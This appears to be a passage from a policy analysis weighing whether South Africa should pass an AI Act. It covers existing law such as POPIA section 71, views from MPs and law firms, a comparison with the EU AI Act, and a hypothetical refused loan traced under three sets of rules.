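Drafting capacity may be the biggest practical obstacle. Parliament's lawyers serve every committee, and probably few have drafted rules for machine learning. DLA Piper said in May that both AI and legal experts should help write any new framework. MPs are only starting to learn the subject, through a training programme under the Deputy Speaker, according to IPU's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026), a summary of the webinar at which Diko spoke. The committee could ask universities for help, but experts can't draft a good clause until MPs decide what it should achieve.

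Even a signed Act can fail if the executive does not want to carry it out. The Assembly's trade committee wrote the National Credit Amendment Act of 2019 to give debt relief to poor households. The President signed it that August, but five years later it still was not in force. An AI Act could set its own starting date, but MPs could not make a department hire inspectors by then, so in practice they would need at least some cooperation from Malatsi.

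### What existing law already covers

South Africa has no AI Act, but several older laws apply to AI systems. The most specific rule, section 71 of POPIA, forbids decisions with legal or other substantial effects on a person if they rest solely on automated processing that profiles attributes such as the person's creditworthiness, health, location or performance at work.

The ban has two main exceptions. The first applies if another law or a code of conduct adequately protects the person. The second covers decisions connected with a contract, if the person got what they asked for or the organisation took appropriate protective measures. Those measures must let the person make representations and give them enough information about the "underlying logic" of the processing to do so usefully.

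The word "solely" leaves a gap in section 71, because if a bank employee glances at the computer's recommendation and clicks "decline", the bank can argue that a person made the decision. European Union data protection law has a similar rule, and the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. South African judges may follow foreign rulings but do not have to, and they have barely interpreted section 71.

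The National Credit Act of 2005 lets lenders design their own scoring models, but bars models that sort applicants by race, sex or any other ground on which the Constitution prohibits unfair discrimination. It also entitles rejected applicants to the main reason in writing.

The equality legislation of 2000 covers discrimination by any company or public body, whether or not AI is involved. It includes indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. Once a complainant makes a basic case, the other side has to prove that it did not discriminate or that the discrimination was fair. This shift in the burden of proof helps complainants who cannot inspect the algorithm.

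The Consumer Protection Act of 2008 makes suppliers liable for injury or property damage from unsafe goods even if they were not negligent, and its definition of goods includes software. The Cybercrimes Act of 2020 punishes hacking and online fraud, whatever tools the criminal used. It also criminalises sharing intimate images without consent, including simulated images, so it covers sexual deepfakes.

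The IPU reports that Diko's committee concluded that POPIA and the Cybercrimes Act were not designed for harms such as algorithmic bias, automated decisions and synthetic content. That conclusion is too sweeping, given section 71 and the offence on simulated images, but the existing laws have large gaps. None requires a company to test an AI system for bias before using it, or lets a single authority see which high-risk systems are in use. They mostly depend on victims to notice the harm and complain.

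Some of these gaps could be closed by amending existing Acts. In September 2025 the justice department was already working with the Law Reform Commission, a state body that proposes changes to the law, to assess how AI would affect legislation, according to SAnews' *Justice department taps into AI to improve its work* (2025).

### The case for an Act now

Supporters of early legislation argue that a policy is not legally binding and that this one is late. One of them is Nokuthula Olorunju, who completed a doctorate in law at the University of Cape Town in September with a thesis on AI, bias and the rule of law. She argues that South Africa should replace its "wait-and-see" approach with a binding framework grounded in the Constitution, according to ITWeb's *UCT research warns SA cannot delay AI regulation* (2026). She accepts that the country once had more pressing things to regulate, but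 thinks the spread of AI means this no longer excuses delay. *The case against a light-touch AI policy for South Africa* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that she does not consider voluntary principles a substitute for binding law.

A policy is also legally insufficient, because ministers can make regulations only where an Act gives them the power. Fasken (2026) accurately described the government's plan when it told clients in March that AI regulations would "flow from the final National AI Policy". But a policy could not give an AI ombudsperson the power to overrule a bank. Parliament would have to pass an Act for that, so each year's delay to the policy also delays the Act.

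The DA wants binding rules on competition, intellectual property and threats to constitutional rights, such as bias. It also wants compulsory labels on AI-generated content. It would sort uses of AI by risk, as the EU does, and put a new Cyber Commissioner in charge of oversight.

The DA proposed the commissioner in a 2023 bill to amend the Constitution. The bill would need 267 votes, two-thirds of the Assembly, and the ANC and DA together have 246. The job calls for a cybersecurity specialist, but judging whether a hiring system is biased takes different skills. The DA acknowledges that South Africa "might not have the necessary capacity and skills" for the role and would train officials.

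The best argument against passing an AI Act now is that it would not protect people quickly. President Zuma signed POPIA in November 2013, the Information Regulator's first members took office three years later, and companies had to comply only from July 2021. An AI Act that created a new regulator could easily take as long. Supporters can fairly answer that this is a reason to start early, and that Parliament could bring the simplest parts into force first. POPIA's history seems to favour a short Act that relies on regulators that already have offices and staff.

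### The case for finishing the policy first

Malatsi has consistently put the policy before legislation. In a written reply to an MP, reported in January in Legalbrief's *SA drafts policy to regulate AI use* (2026), he said turning the policy into legislation was still a long way off because the public, industry and academics had to comment on the policy first.

His position differs from his party's mostly in urgency. The DA also wants guidelines and regulatory sandboxes to serve as "interim guardrails" while the state develops laws. The party complains that the government's 2024 framework overregulates the industry, an odd complaint because hardly anything in the framework was enforceable.

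The strongest reason for waiting is that a law needs settled aims. A policy can leave liability for further study, but a court applying an Act needs an answer. According to DLA Piper, the withdrawn draft left open whether liability would be strict (meaning that a victim need not prove fault), whether companies could contract out of it, how responsibility would be divided along the supply chain, and what penalties would apply. If MPs guessed at the answers, they might have to amend the Act almost at once.

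Writing the policy first also forces departments to argue among themselves before a bill binds them. The Treasury can say what it will pay for, and the health department can explain which rules its hospitals could follow. A bill introduced by MPs would skip most of this discussion between departments.

But six years of work on the policy have not settled these questions either. Parliamentary hearings might do better, because a committee considering a bill has to vote on each clause. At the IPU webinar, the Kenyan MP Ali Ahmed, whose country has an Artificial Intelligence Bill, described the dilemma as either legislating too early on a subject that is still changing or waiting too long.

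The argument for waiting is much stronger for a broad Act than for a narrow one. Parliament doesn't need a national AI policy to decide whether a bank should be able to avoid section 71 by having an employee click a button, and it could fix that with a few lines of legislation.

### The case for existing regulators

Others would leave most AI regulation to existing sector regulators. In February the DCDT told MPs that the risks of AI in healthcare differ from those in finance or telecoms. Baker McKenzie likened the department's plan to the approaches of Britain and India, and contrasted it with the EU's single comprehensive law.

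Diko made a similar case in a July speech to the Naspers and Prosus symposium, reported by Mzekandaba (2026) in *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime*. She called good governance a precondition for innovation. She said that only 33 of 178 countries had passed AI legislation, most of them in the EU, and that no single model would suit everyone. She argued that the rules have to adapt continuously because AI "does not evolve in legislative cycles".

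Her example was the long dispute over set-top boxes, which South Africans with older televisions need to receive digital broadcasts. The country missed the 2015 international deadline to switch off its analogue signal and had still not finished ten years later. Diko concluded that by the time officials had regulated one technology, another had replaced it, and that waiting for perfect rules was a luxury.

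She also said the committee considered the existing institutions "sufficient", provided they were better coordinated. She named ICASA, the Competition Commission and the National Consumer Commission as the main regulators already dealing with AI products. A separate forum would align the work of ICASA, the Film and Publication Board, the Information Regulator and the authority that runs South Africa's internet domain names.

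If that was still her view in November, she would probably resist an Act that set up a new AI regulator, but she could support one that gave existing regulators clearer duties. In May she had argued against both rushing to legislate and delaying engagement.

Industry and the law firms mostly take the same view. Critics quoted by ITWeb Brainstorm wanted simpler wording and less bureaucracy. DLA Piper wanted the state to build on POPIA and avoid duplicate rules. It also thought the draft treated AI too much as a risk and too little as an industry. Michalsons expected the Information Regulator to become the main point of contact, because so much of AI involves personal data.

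Companies benefit from lighter rules, but that does not make the argument wrong. A health regulator already knows how to recognise a dangerous medical device, and a new AI authority would take years to learn this.

The best reply is that coordination cannot give a regulator powers it lacks. ICASA can set conditions for broadcasters and phone companies but cannot inspect a hospital. The Information Regulator can act on personal data but not on an unsafe industrial robot. Diko's forum also leaves out the financial regulators and the Human Rights Commission, which are among the most important bodies for a case of biased lending.

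Part of Diko's own speech suggests a need for new law. She said current laws deal with the data that goes into an AI system and with the transparency of what comes out, but "remain largely silent on what happens in between", which she called a "reasoning governance gap". Current laws address this gap more than she implied. Section 71 of POPIA already refers to a system's underlying logic, and the National Credit Act restricts how lenders build their scoring models.

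A rule that required a full account of an AI system's reasoning would also be hard to follow. Developers cannot reliably trace how a large neural network reaches an answer, and the system's own explanation may be wrong. Testing is more practical. For example, an inspector can submit the same loan application with two different addresses and see whether the decision changes. Regulators would need a clear legal power to demand access for such tests, which may be the best argument for combining an Act with sector regulators.

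South Africa could have one set of AI rules without one all-purpose regulator, an approach Ireland is already trying. Ireland applies the EU's AI Act through 15 sector regulators, and a new AI Office gives them expertise and coordinates their work, according to the IPU.

### What the EU's AI Act adds to the comparison

The withdrawn draft modelled its risk levels on those in the EU's AI Act. The EU also started with a policy. The European Commission published a white paper in February 2020 and proposed the law 14 months later. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025.

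The heavier duties on high-risk systems are taking much longer to come into force. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date, almost eight years after the white paper, applies to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. The later one applies to AI inside products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

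One reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. South Africa has fewer specialists than the EU and would probably face the same problem, and the DCDT's three-year plan included nothing to prevent it.

The EU postponed these duties without repealing them, though opponents of an early Act can cite the delay as evidence that Europe moved too fast. James Geoghegan, an Irish MP, told the IPU webinar that EU countries wanted to simplify major laws to help innovation while strengthening protection against child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. This suggests that South Africa's Parliament could ban a few clearly harmful uses early and take more time over the rest.

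Copying the whole Act would be a mistake. Much of it concerns products sold across 27 countries, and the DA is right that South Africa should not simply adopt other countries' priorities. For instance, apartheid's effect on where people live makes an address much more sensitive in South Africa than in most of Europe.

### One refused loan under three sets of rules

Suppose a nurse in Soweto with a steady salary and no bad debts applies to a bank for a R50,000 loan. The bank's software refuses within seconds, and her address counted heavily against her.

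Today she can ask the bank for its main reason in writing under the National Credit Act. The bank might reply that her score was too low, which is true but doesn't help her much. Because software alone made the decision to refuse her request, POPIA also requires the bank to let her make representations and to tell her enough about the software's logic to do so. If the bank refuses, she can complain to the Information Regulator, which can order it to comply and fine it up to R10 million if it ignores the order. She can also sue for damages under POPIA without proving that the bank was negligent.

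If she suspects discrimination, she can go to an Equality Court. She has a respectable argument, because the Constitutional Court held in *City Council of Pretoria v Walker* (1998) that treating people differently based on where they live could amount to indirect racial discrimination. The bank would then have to justify its use of addresses. The court can award damages or order an audit of the bank's practices.

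These rights are good on paper, but it is hard for her to find out that her address mattered, because she sees only her own refusal while the bank holds the records of thousands of applicants. She also has to know which of several bodies to approach. She has no general right to the loan, because a lender may refuse credit on reasonable commercial grounds.

The withdrawn draft would have simplified her complaint, since she could have taken it to the AI Ombudsperson without working out which law the bank had broken. But neither the Ombudsperson nor the AI Regulatory Authority could have forced the bank to do anything until Parliament passed an Act. The Superfund would probably not have paid her, because the bank clearly made the decision.

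A European-style Act would help her mainly before she applied. The EU treats credit scoring as high-risk, so the software's developer would have to check its data for bias and keep technical records, and the bank would have to assess the effect on people's rights before using it. Somebody might then have noticed the problem with addresses. After a refusal, she could demand a clear explanation of the software's part in the decision, even if an employee made the final choice, and complain to the responsible authority.

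The EU's Act would not compensate her, however, and she would still depend on data protection or equality law for damages, as she does now. A South African Act could add a right to compensation, or let the Information Regulator collect refusal rates by area from every large lender. She cannot collect those figures herself, and Parliament could adopt the second measure without creating a new institution.
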